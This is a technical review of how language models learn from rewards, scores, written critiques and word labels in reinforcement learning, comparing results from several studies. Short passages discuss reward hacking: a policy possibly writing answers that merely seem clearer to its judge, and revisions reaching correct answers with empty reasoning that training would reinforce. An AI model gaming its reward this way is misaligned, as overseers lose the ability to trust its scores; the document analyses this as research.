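This holds for every rule, including random ones. Replacing 0.9 with "excellent" adds no information about the answer, although the policy may have learned more about the word than about the number. If a model learns better from the labels, the reason must be how it uses them. For example, a coarser signal may remove spurious differences, as discretised reward models are intended to do.

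The inequality no longer applies if the label depends on anything besides the score. A judge who rereads the answer before choosing a label can add information, and so can a second judge.

Information can also be lost at each later step, as when a judge reduces a critique to a score and an algorithm turns the score into an advantage. Tayal and colleagues suggest that future work might use rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a signal for a given amount of error, to measure how much of a critique's information remains after it is reduced to a scalar.

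### When every answer gets the same reward

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compares them with each other. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For pass-or-fail rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages in closed form. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\hat{p})/\hat{p}}$ and each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})}$. With one pass among eight answers, these are 2.65 and −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

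When each answer passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of a unanimous group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard prompt with a success rate of $p = 0.1$ and a group size of $G = 8$, for which 43% of groups are unanimous. Groups of four would raise this to 66%, and groups of 16 would lower it to 19% but require twice as many samples as groups of eight.

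Real training can produce more unanimous groups than the average success rate suggests, because models tend to solve some problems nearly always and others almost never. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With groups of four and a success rate of about 25%, the formula predicts that 32% of groups will be unanimous. In the one run where they logged it, the figure was 69%, with 55% of groups all wrong and 14% all right.

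*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the task was too hard for the model and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. In another run, a 32-billion-parameter model learned steadily even though 70% of steps had zero reward, and Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing the progress. As a model improves, it succeeds on every attempt at more of the easy prompts, so Verma recommends logging, from the start, the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward.

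When every answer in a group fails, subtracting the group average discards the information that they were all wrong. Nie and colleagues replaced the average with a fixed midpoint, so every pass had an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. Since probabilities sum to 1, making failures less likely must make successes more likely. After 200 steps with groups of four, accuracy averaged 73.8% over seven runs, against 28.4% with the usual normalisation. Both methods used the same rewards of 0 and 1, so the whole gain came from how the algorithm used them.

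That gap may not be typical. It shrank to 85.8% against 81.7% with groups of eight, and the fixed midpoint did slightly worse on the harder MATH-500 test, at 29.3% against 32.3%. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main GSM8K evaluation but 81.4% in a separate test on 200 problems, with random sampling and a limit of 512 tokens. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from giving answers in a form that the main evaluation accepted.

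### When graded rewards help

Graded rewards can also preserve more information, because they can give different scores to two wrong answers when one is worse than the other. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied several reward rules to the same judgments of 6,000 answers. A pass-or-fail rule gave zero reward to 99.65% of the answers, while a linear score gave a positive reward to 62%.

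But a difference in reward is useful only if it reflects a difference in quality. Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite search queries. On the untrained model, a pass-or-fail reward differed between rewrites in the same group for 6.5% of groups, and a graded retrieval score did so for 41%. Training on the pass-or-fail reward made the model worse, and it found a relevant passage in the top three results for 68.0% of questions. With the graded score, the figure was 71.9%, the same as searching with the original question. The researchers then added scores from a rubric based on experts' judgments of about 100 rewrites, which contributed new information about quality. The success rate rose to 74.0%, although the share of groups with differing rewards rose only to about 44%.

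A controlled comparison in code generation found no lasting benefit from partial credit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, rewarded programs either for passing every test or for the fraction of tests they passed. They used three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and 16 attempts per problem. In the main experiment, the fractional reward sped up early learning, but the two resulting models solved almost the same share of test problems on the first attempt, 40.9% and 40.6%. With 16 attempts, the model trained on all-or-nothing rewards solved 57.6%, and the one trained on fractional rewards solved 55.6%. Switching from fractional to all-or-nothing rewards a third of the way through training didn't produce a clear advantage either.

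Li and colleagues attributed the problem to the fraction of tests passed being an unreliable measure of how close a program is to correct. One program with a fundamentally unsuitable method passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while another with a better method and a logical error passed fewer. To see how common this was, they had DeepSeek-R1 classify failed attempts at 392 problems as either close to a correct solution or fundamentally misguided. In 36.5% of the 318 problems that had both kinds of attempt, the best misguided attempt passed more tests than the best close one. The classification depends on one model's judgment, but it explains how a finer score could steer training toward worse methods.

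Partial credit can hold a model back even when the rewards rank answers correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which training pushes each answer up in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a half-right answer has probability 0.3 and reward 0.5, a fully right one has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and all other answers get 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the push is $0.3 \times 0.34 = 0.102$ for the half-right answer and $0.01 \times 0.84 = 0.0084$ for the right one, a difference of about twelve times. If the half-right answer also got 0, training would push up only the right answer.

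Shang and colleagues saw this effect in Qwen3-1.7B when they asked it to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving a reward only for satisfying both led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including some where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

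The type of task also matters. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compared exact-match rewards with partial credit for overlapping words, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The averages over five benchmarks were nearly identical, at 48.0 and 48.2. Partial credit helped with factual questions, where an answer that shares most of its words with the correct one is often nearly right, but hurt in arithmetic. There, one wrong digit can make an answer wrong even if the rest of it matches.

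Other parts of the reward can also override fine differences more easily than large ones. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applied the same length adjustment to graded and binarised rewards for stored answers. The adjustment changed the sign of the advantage for 11.73% of answers with graded rewards and 0.30% with binary ones. Developers who use finer-grained rewards may therefore have to be more careful about the other parts of the reward.

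### Which fault did the answer have?

A score treats quality as a single quantity, but the redundant function and the one full of typos have different kinds of faults. If both score 0.8, a more precise judge might give them 0.80 and 0.81, but the extra digit would not identify either fault. A developer could use 0.801 as a code for redundancy and 0.802 for typos, but an algorithm that maximises reward would treat typos as slightly better than redundancy.

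Suppose a judge checks for four faults, each present in half of all answers and independent of the others. The full list of findings carries 4 bits of information. The number of faults carries only 2.03 bits, because an answer with one fault gets the same count whichever fault it is. Writing the count with more decimal places does not recover the lost information.

The same loss occurs when developers add several rewards together. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, such as correctness and format. If the first answer earns neither reward, GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising discards information about the trade-offs between them.

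Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately before adding them. An answer that earns both rewards has an advantage of 1.41 over one that earns neither, before a final rescaling. The method raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Verma, who worked with one or a few GPUs, lists it as an idea that failed.

Separate normalisation still produces one number per answer. If one answer is correct but badly formatted and the other is wrong but well formatted, the advantages for correctness and formatting cancel within each answer, and the policy learns nothing. Liu and colleagues present a three-answer case, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 for one property and 0, 0, 1 for the other, as one where their method preserves the difference, but with equal weights those advantages cancel too. Unequal weights would break the tie by making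 one property count more, but the policy would still receive no indication of what was wrong with either answer. The signal would need separate parts that the policy can read, such as a label for each fault or a written critique, to provide that information.

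## Do written critiques teach more than scores?

Most of the evidence suggests that a model learns more from a written critique than from a score, as one would expect, because a critique can identify a fault, show where it occurs and suggest a repair. But some of the critiques in these studies contain hardly any of this detail, and the largest gains come from a critic far bigger than the model it trains.

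### Critiques without the details

The experiment with the feedback-conditional policy comes closest to a direct comparison, because one judge supplied both signals. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano read each answer alongside the correct final result. In a single reply, it wrote a casual reaction like a user's, a reviewer's assessment and a score from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-base on the reviewer's assessments in some runs and on the scores, using GRPO, in others.

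The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning.

| Training | Signal | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | Right or wrong | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Critique conditioning on stored answers | Critiques | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | Scores | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | Right or wrong, then scores | 37.1 | 47.5 |
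| Critique conditioning, then bootstrapping | Critiques | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Conditioning on stored critiques did slightly worse than discarding the wrong answers. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from bootstrapping on new answers.

Bootstrapping's final lead of 0.3 points over GRPO is effectively a tie. Two of the five mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either would raise the average by 0.67 points. Bootstrapping was ahead on three tests and GRPO on two. The optimiser's settings made a bigger difference than the form of the signal. With batches a quarter of the size and one gradient step per batch instead of four, bootstrapping reached only 35.3%.

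Matching GRPO on mathematics is still an achievement for a method that never turns the critique into a reward, but the result does not test detailed critiques. The judge's instructions limited the reviewer's summary to adjectives and adverbs, and ruled out any mention of where the answer went wrong or how to improve it. A typical summary calls an answer correct, clear and succinct. In effect, the judge gave each answer several quality labels at once, for properties such as correctness, rigour and clarity. Such labels can distinguish a redundant function from one full of typos, but they do not show where the typos are.

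Vaguer feedback also worked fairly well. When Luo and colleagues used the casual reactions instead, in the small-batch setting, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still 5.8 points above the untrained model. The judge had to keep these reactions purely subjective, without quoting the answer or mentioning a formula. Free text does not always work this well. ALT, a similar method, failed with unconstrained feedback.

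Luo and colleagues selected the stored answers by correctness and the positive critiques by score, and their judge had the answer key. Their description of the results as achieved "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering" is therefore true of the training loss but not of the whole procedure. The experiment shows that words can replace the reward in the loss, but it does not show how well the method would work with no scores or answer key anywhere in the process.

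### How well did the model follow its critiques?

After the first stage of training, Luo and colleagues tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with different critiques in the prompt. It got 68.5% right when asked for answers that would earn full praise and 17.1% right when asked for answers that would earn wholly negative critiques, and the second set of answers was more than twice as long. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with ordinary instruction training, scored between 76% and 78% whichever critique the prompt requested. The feedback-conditional policy had therefore learned to use the critiques in a way that an ordinary assistant does not.

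The untrained model scored 63.8%. Asking the trained model for an answer that would be praised raised accuracy by 4.7 points, to 68.5%, while asking for one that would be criticized lowered it by 46.7 points, to 17.1%. The gain is far below the theoretical ideal. The judge could check the answer key, so nearly all the answers its critiques called correct should have been correct. A model that fitted such data perfectly would be right on nearly every problem that the original model could sometimes solve. Evidently, learning what a bad answer looks like is much easier than learning which of several plausible answers is right.

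The model also learned unintended associations. One critique described an answer as correct and clear, but slightly verbose and with superfluous code. With this critique as the target, the model included code in 74.3% of its answers, compared with 22.7% when the target was full praise. But its accuracy fell to 53.9%, well below the untrained model's, even though the target was a critique of a correct answer. Code was also common when the target was a negative critique (55.6%), so the model may have learned to associate the mention of code with failure.

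### Does a lower score mean less reward hacking?

Later in training, GPT-5-nano scored the GRPO model's answers higher than the bootstrapped model's, although the two models were about equally accurate on the tests. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking.

A simpler explanation is that GRPO trained the policy to raise this particular score, and critique conditioning did not. The score was for overall quality, and the judge had also assessed rigour, completeness and clarity, which a test of final answers doesn't measure. GRPO's answers may have scored higher because they were clearer, or the policy may have hacked its reward by writing answers that only seemed clearer to GPT-5-nano. People or a different judge could settle this by rating both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. A fall in GRPO's accuracy as its score kept rising would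 also suggest hacking, but equal accuracy at a higher score is compatible with both possibilities.

Critique conditioning failed in a similar way when praise for concision made answers shorter and training unstable. Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing critiques about length from the pool, much as a developer might repair a faulty reward.

### Learning to do without the critic

Song and colleagues gave detailed critiques a better test. Their critic, Qwen3-235B, analysed each attempt step by step, then wrote up to 200 words with concrete hints, ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The learner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read the critique and tried again. Users will not usually supply a critique before they get an answer, so the aim was to improve the learner's first attempt. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* calls feedback like this, which is available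 during training but not when the model is used, "privileged information".

Simply running GRPO on both attempts, with the critique in the prompt for the second, can increase a model's reward by making it better at using critiques without improving its first attempts. To address this, Song and colleagues add one of two further training objectives.

The first is self-distillation, which trains the model to give its revised answer without seeing the critique. For question $x$, first attempts $y_0$ and revised answers $y_1$, each revised answer contributes

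$$\left(R(x, y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_0^j)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $N$ the size of the group.

The average in the formula comes from the first attempts, so the model can still learn when every revised answer is right. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts are right and, thanks to the critiques, all the revised answers are. If training compared the revised answers with each other, as GRPO normally would, they would all have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Compared with the first attempts, each has an advantage of 0.75. In experiments on logic puzzles and mathematics, using the average of the first attempts clearly worked better than using the average of the revised answers.

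The update is biased because the revised answers came from a model that could read the critique. An exact correction would multiply each term by the ratio of the answer's probability without the critique to its probability with it. On AIME problems, the logarithm of this ratio averaged 142 for a whole answer, so the correction would have been very unstable. Song and colleagues left it out. Versions that kept the correction but capped its size did worse.

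The other objective, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique $c$ from the question and its own attempt, by minimising

$$-E\left[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\right]$$

alongside the usual reinforcement learning. The attraction is that a failed attempt now provides something to learn from. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to estimate reliably, from pass-or-fail rewards alone, which way to move in any given direction. A critique provides a paragraph of text every time. Song and colleagues prove for a simplified model that predicting critiques can change internal representations that rare rewards hardly affect. They do not prove that the change raises the reward.

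Learning to predict critiques can also do harm. Luo and colleagues tried critique fine-tuning, which trains only on this task, using vague summaries from GPT-5-nano as the critiques. Average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. The successful version used specific critiques and added the prediction task to reinforcement learning.

The table shows results for first attempts, with no critique available. The puzzle and mathematics figures are percentages, and a language model graded the writing out of 10.

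| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (trained on DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
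| AIME 2024 (trained on DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains on two of the three puzzles are very large. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out which of five islanders are lying from their statements, and in Shortest Path it finds a route through a small grid. A program generated both the training and test puzzles, so a method learned in training also works on the test. In mathematics, where the test problems differ more from the training problems, the lead over the better GRPO run is between 2 and 6 points on MATH500 and about one extra problem out of 30 on AIME.

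On Shortest Path, critiques also gave the model information that rewards could not. With ordinary GRPO, the model got stuck answering that no route existed, whatever the grid. That answer earns zero on every solvable grid, so the rewards gave no indication of what to do instead. In one of the published examples, the critic pointed out a legal move that the model had overlooked, and the model found the route on its second attempt.

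A revision can reach the correct answer without sound reasoning. In a published Knights and Knaves example, the critic objects to circular reasoning and suggests testing assumptions. The revised answer assigns all five roles correctly, but most of its text describes how to approach the puzzle, and it never works through the cases. Because the reward depends on the final roles, self-distillation would teach the model to write this answer along with its empty reasoning.

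Other recent methods also use critiques to help the model find a better answer and a scalar reward to check whether the answer has improved. *MulFeRL* (2026) brings in verbal feedback only when every answer to a problem has earned zero, the case in which the model learns nothing from GRPO. The model tries again with the feedback, and a verifier checks for progress. *More Than a Score* (2026), which applies critiques to recommendation systems, describes several such combinations of critiques and rewards.

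### Turning a critique into local scores

A critique can also improve training when the policy never reads it. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used written feedback to attach rewards to particular phrases. GPT-4o reasoned about an answer, wrote a critique, and then quoted the phrases it judged good or poor based on that critique. In a summary of a writer's post, for example, it marked "200 page unpublished novel" as good and "first time author" as poor. Tokens in good phrases got a reward of 1, tokens in poor phrases −1, and all other tokens 0. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce such critiques and markings, and used its markings as rewards in PPO.

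Local rewards make it easier for the algorithm to credit the right words. When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, PPO typically discounts it for much earlier words. With a discount factor of 0.95 per token, moving a reward 20 tokens earlier makes it count about 2.8 times as much for the words before it.

Wang and colleagues compared the full method with PPO using a single score per answer, and with a version in which GPT-4o marked phrases without first writing out its reasoning. For summaries, ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary. The code column shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four tests, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

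| Training | Summaries | Code | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Marked phrases, no written reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

When the judge didn't write out its reasoning first, local rewards did worse than a single score on code and AlpacaEval. Making rewards local is therefore not enough if the judge puts them in the wrong places, and writing a critique first seems to help it choose where to put them. Marking more of the text made results worse. When GPT-4o labelled individual tokens throughout, it gave rewards to about 70% of them, including many function words, compared with about 30% under the full method, and the ROUGE-L score fell to 0.196.

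On general questions, the trained reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and GPT-4o had marked fewer than half of the tokens that the reward model marked. The policy still improved, perhaps because a token gets a reward of 0 when the reward model misses its fault. The method made each training step 9% to 11% slower.

Text2Grad uses a critique to locate errors but loses its explanation of how to fix them. A reward of −1 makes the phrase "first time author" less likely, but the model has to find out by trial and error what to write instead.

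### Revising the text and leaving the model alone

Suggested fixes are most useful to a system that can act on them immediately. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses critiques to improve a piece of text, such as a prompt, the code for a drawing or the written formula of a molecule. An evaluator compares each new version with the best one so far, picks which one to keep and explains why. A language model then reads all the explanations to date and proposes the next version.

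The argument for this method is an analogy with gradients. A critique can indicate which way to change a text, so the search doesn't have to try every direction and check whether each change made things better or worse. Lee and colleagues prove that this gives a large advantage in an idealised setting where critiques point roughly in the right direction, but they present the proof as motivation, not as a guarantee for real text.

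A written critique can reveal a weakness that a score hides. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares a new molecule with metoprolol, a common heart drug, for blocking a particular protein. The score combines how tightly a molecule binds with how drug-like it is, and the new molecule scores higher, 5.04 to 4.24. The detailed feedback shows that it binds less tightly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would attach to the protein. A chemist would try adding one. Over several proteins, Feedback Descent, which uses written feedback, needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulated binding tests than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. Some of this advantage comes from extra information, since the evaluator also supplied computed chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds, and the prompt described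 the target protein.

Lee and colleagues also improved prompts for Qwen3-8B on four tasks, giving each method the same number of attempts. The original prompts averaged 48.8, GRPO 51.1 and Feedback Descent 62.4. GEPA, a rival method that also uses written reflection, averaged 61.3. MIPROv2, which searches for good instructions and examples without written critiques, averaged 55.1, so about a third of Feedback Descent's lead over GRPO could come from changing the prompt instead of the weights.

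Song and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they built their own version of Feedback Descent for Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 5.5% on Knights and Knaves, slightly below the untrained model, and 41.5% or 42.4% on MATH500, well below GRPO. However, their version used at most 200 training examples and five rounds of revision, while reinforcement learning on the puzzles used 19,800 examples. A better prompt can draw out an ability the model already has, and can do so with few resources, but it probably can't teach an 8-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles that it almost always gets wrong.

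A revised prompt can also score higher on one benchmark and lower on another. In the same comparison, Feedback Descent raised the LitBench score from 4.20 to 8.25 but lowered the WritingBench score from 5.71 to 5.30.

### Content, computation or a stronger critic?

Methods that use critiques often use more computation, because the model makes a second attempt or revises over several rounds. The extra computation could account for much of the gain in the drawing experiments by Lee and colleagues. After five rounds of feedback, Feedback Descent's drawings won most comparisons with the baseline, but the baseline had only one attempt to produce its best design. A fairer baseline would have revised its design for five rounds without seeing critiques, keeping the winner each time.

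Extra attempts don't explain the results on Knights and Knaves or Shortest Path. The two-attempt version of GRPO also had revised answers and critiques to learn from, yet its first attempts on these puzzles were no better than those of ordinary GRPO. On Shortest Path, it learned to use critiques, solving 83.6% of grids with the critic's help but only 38.4% without it. Self-distillation solved 83.0% without it. Binary Matrix is the exception, since two-attempt GRPO reached 95.0% without either of the added objectives.

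The best evidence that the content of the critiques matters comes from another experiment by Song and colleagues. They replaced each critique with a sentence that stated only whether the previous answer was correct, and kept the second attempt, the reward and the training method the same. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, so a good part of the gain comes from knowing where the error is or how to fix it.

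That knowledge came from a critic with about 29 times as many parameters as the learner, and it sometimes included the solution. In the Shortest Path example, the critic traced the entire route to the destination. In a mathematics example, the critic corrected an addition error, which gave the learner the final answer, 56,841. When the learner then trains on its revised answer, it learns partly from the larger model's work, as in ordinary distillation, where a small model imitates a large one.

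In mathematics, the learner still did much better with a critique than without one, even after training. Before training, reading a critique raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3%. After self-distillation on the DAPO problems, it scored 54.8% alone and 72.5% with a critique, a difference of about 18 points. Repeating the experiment with a critic the same size as the learner, or training the learner directly on the large model's solutions, would show how much of the improvement comes from the written critiques and how much from the critic being a larger model.

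Text2Grad provides some evidence that critiques can work even when they don't come from a powerful model. When human feedback replaced GPT-4o's, its summaries scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.291 for the full method and 0.262 for PPO. The result covers one task, and the people giving feedback may well have been better judges of a summary than the 8-billion-parameter policy was.

Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger critic to use. Song and colleagues raise this objection to distillation, but it also applies to part of their own evidence. These developers can still get specific feedback from experts, or from tools such as compilers and test suites, which can locate an error in a program no matter how capable its author is. Critiques from a weaker or equal model are more likely to be wrong, and Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to follow critiques may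 follow the wrong ones too. A check on the revised answer, such as the rewards in self-distillation, can filter out many of these mistakes if someone can tell whether the answer is right.

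## Do word labels teach better than numbers that carry the same verdict?

Word labels probably teach somewhat better than numbers that carry the same verdict, at least in small models. In the best-controlled comparison, a model learned faster from labels such as "Excellent" and "Horrible" than from new symbols that stood for the same verdicts. Relabelling a score cannot add information about the answers, so any real advantage would most likely come from what the model already knows about the words. But the main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, most of the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and several comparisons changed other things besides the label.

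### Symbols, attribute values and words

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) conditions a model on reward tokens, which are new vocabulary entries that have no meaning at first. The method samples text, scores it, sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into equal groups, five in most of the experiments, each with its own token. It then uses the tokens as labels for conditional training over several rounds, with a KL penalty in the loss.

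Lu and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 large less toxic, with scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. They generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score, which averaged 0.527 for the original model, 0.218 after PPO and 0.196 after Quark. Training on the best group alone lowered toxicity further but made the text much less fluent and varied, so learning from the worse groups was useful too.

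New tokens have the practical advantage of being easier to delete than a word like "toxic". Before releasing a model, a developer can delete the tokens for the toxic groups, which makes it harder for anyone to request toxic text.

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used numerical labels for conditional training. A model trained on human annotations rated the responses in existing datasets on attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness, and these ratings became the labels. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to Llama 2 70B with ratings from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested ratings. Its revised version samples several responses and trains the model towards the ideal conditional distribution.

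ALT, the method of Abadal Lloret and colleagues, uses ordinary words as labels. In the toxicity and summarization experiments, a scoring model ranked the samples as in Quark, and the label only named the fifth a sample fell in. "Nontoxic" therefore marked the least toxic fifth of samples, as Quark's best token did.

The table compares ALT with Quark. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a method's summary to one from a model trained with PPO.

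| Task and model | Measure | New tokens (Quark) | Words (ALT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, GPT-2 large | Average highest toxicity score | 0.148 | 0.082 |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 large | Prompts with any toxic continuation | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Summaries, GPT-J 6B | Win rate on Reddit posts | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Summaries, GPT-J 6B | Win rate on news articles | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Summaries, GPT-J 6B | Reward model's score | 3.52 | 3.58 |

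### How good are the controls?

The summarization experiment has the best controls, because Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained both versions themselves. In each round, the model wrote 96 summaries of each of 2,048 Reddit posts. A reward model ranked the summaries of each post, and training used two from each fifth of the ranking. Summaries from the best fifth were labeled with a new token in one version and with the word "Excellent" in the other.

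Quark and ALT ended with similar scores from the reward model. The starting model's summaries averaged 2.89, and Quark raised that average by 0.63 and ALT by 0.69. ALT learned faster, though, which would fit a head start that mattered less as training went on.

The difference was much larger in GPT-4's judgments, and with 1,000 Reddit posts, a 14-point gap is too big to be explained by the choice of posts. GPT-4's judgments also differed from the reward model's scores for Quark, whose summaries had a higher average reward than PPO's (3.52 against 3.38) but lost most of the comparisons. GPT-4's judgments must have depended on something that the reward model missed or weighted less. A preference for long summaries doesn't explain ALT's lead over Quark, because ALT's summaries were slightly shorter. Quark may have copied more from the posts, since its summaries were even more predictable to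 the starting model than that model's own. In one published example, Quark's summary consists almost entirely of sentences from the post, although ALT's summary of the same post also copies a long passage.

Both methods used about 19,000 training prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO. Word labels can't explain this reduction, since Quark achieved it too. The experiment shows that words worked better than blank symbols, but it didn't compare words with numerals, such as 5 for the best fifth and 1 for the worst.

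The toxicity result looks more impressive but has weaker controls. Abadal Lloret and colleagues did not retrain Quark but rescored the 2022 model's output with the 2023 version of Perspective API. The change of scorer lowered the model's score by about a quarter, from 0.196 to 0.148. ALT also learned from the 2023 version, which was then used to test it, while Quark had learned from an older one. ALT's loss includes a term, optional in Quark, that encourages varied output. Any of these differences could account for part of ALT's lead.

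Another problem is that the headline claim, that ALT reduced toxicity by 62% compared with PPO, uses PPO's score from 2022. If PPO's score had fallen by the same proportion as Quark's, it would be about 0.165, and the reduction would be about 50%. On a second set of creative-writing prompts, ALT scored 0.113 and Quark 0.193, but Quark's score probably comes from the old scorer too, because it exactly matches the one Lu and colleagues reported in 2022.

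### Separating "helpful" from "very helpful"

The dialogue experiment compared words with numbers. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled responses from Pythia 2.8B as "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful". For the numerical version, the researchers translated each label into a SteerLM-style string. "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2", and "Harmless and helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:1". Each label had its own string, so the two versions carried the same verdicts.

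During training with word labels, the number of "Harmless and very helpful" responses rose by 49% and the number of "Harmful" responses fell by half. "Harmless and helpful" responses became less common almost throughout training, so the model had learned to tell the top two labels apart. With numerical strings, neither of the top two categories grew. The model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or changing the subject.

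This is a fair test of the labels but not of SteerLM as Dong and colleagues designed it. Their method trains once on existing responses rated by a specialised model, with an optional round of new samples at the end. Abadal Lloret and colleagues instead ran 20 rounds with new samples labelled by GPT-3.5, as they did for ALT.

The strings also contain the words "harmful" and "helpful", and only the levels are numbers. Even the best label therefore starts with "harmful", and the model has to learn that the 0 after it reverses the meaning. A model might learn better from "safety:2,helpfulness:2", or from a plain grade of 4 out of 4.

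The numerical run may also have failed for reasons unrelated to its labels. The perplexity of its text, which measures how improbable the text is under the starting model, became very large. In one published example, a user asks for a prank to play on a sister, and the model's reply repeats the claim that the sister is "not actually a person who is living in the world". This looks like a general breakdown. The researchers had dropped the KL penalty for these runs, and keeping it or changing other settings might have prevented the problem.

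GPT-3.5 both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so some of the improvement could be in traits that only GPT-3.5 rates highly. The toxicity experiment has the same weakness, since it used Perspective API for both. This makes the size of the improvement uncertain, but it doesn't explain why words did better than numbers, because both versions had the same judge. The GPT-4 win rates for summaries are the main evidence from a judge that had no part in the training.

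### When the judge chooses its own words

If words teach better than symbols, free-form comments might teach better than fixed word labels. Abadal Lloret and colleagues tried this for summaries. GPT-3.5 analysed each summary for coherence, accuracy and coverage, wrote a comment of at most ten words, and gave a score out of 3. The researchers trained the model to write summaries conditioned on these comments, and generated new samples using comments that had come with a score of 3.

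The summaries changed but did not improve. The reward model scored them 2.82, slightly below the starting model's 2.89. GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's summaries 51% of the time and to PPO's summaries 33% of the time.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues blame inconsistency because they saw GPT-3.5 give contradictory comments on the same summary. Some comments in their published examples also reveal little about a summary's score. One summary scored 2 with a comment that it "Lacks depth in coverage and emotional context" but is accurate and concise, while another scored 1 with a comment that it lacks depth in coverage and context but is concise and coherent. They also suggest that small models may struggle with long feedback, but this is unlikely to be the cause because the comments have at most ten words.

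The comparison with fixed labels is indirect because, for summaries, the labels and the free comments came from different judges. GPT-3.5 wrote the free comments, which failed. The fixed labels that worked came from a reward model trained on human preferences, which the researchers also used to help evaluate the results. GPT-3.5's own fixed labels worked too, but those were for dialogue. It may have been a worse judge of summaries, whatever form its verdicts took. The researchers could have tested this by having it choose between "Excellent" and "Horrible" for the same summaries.

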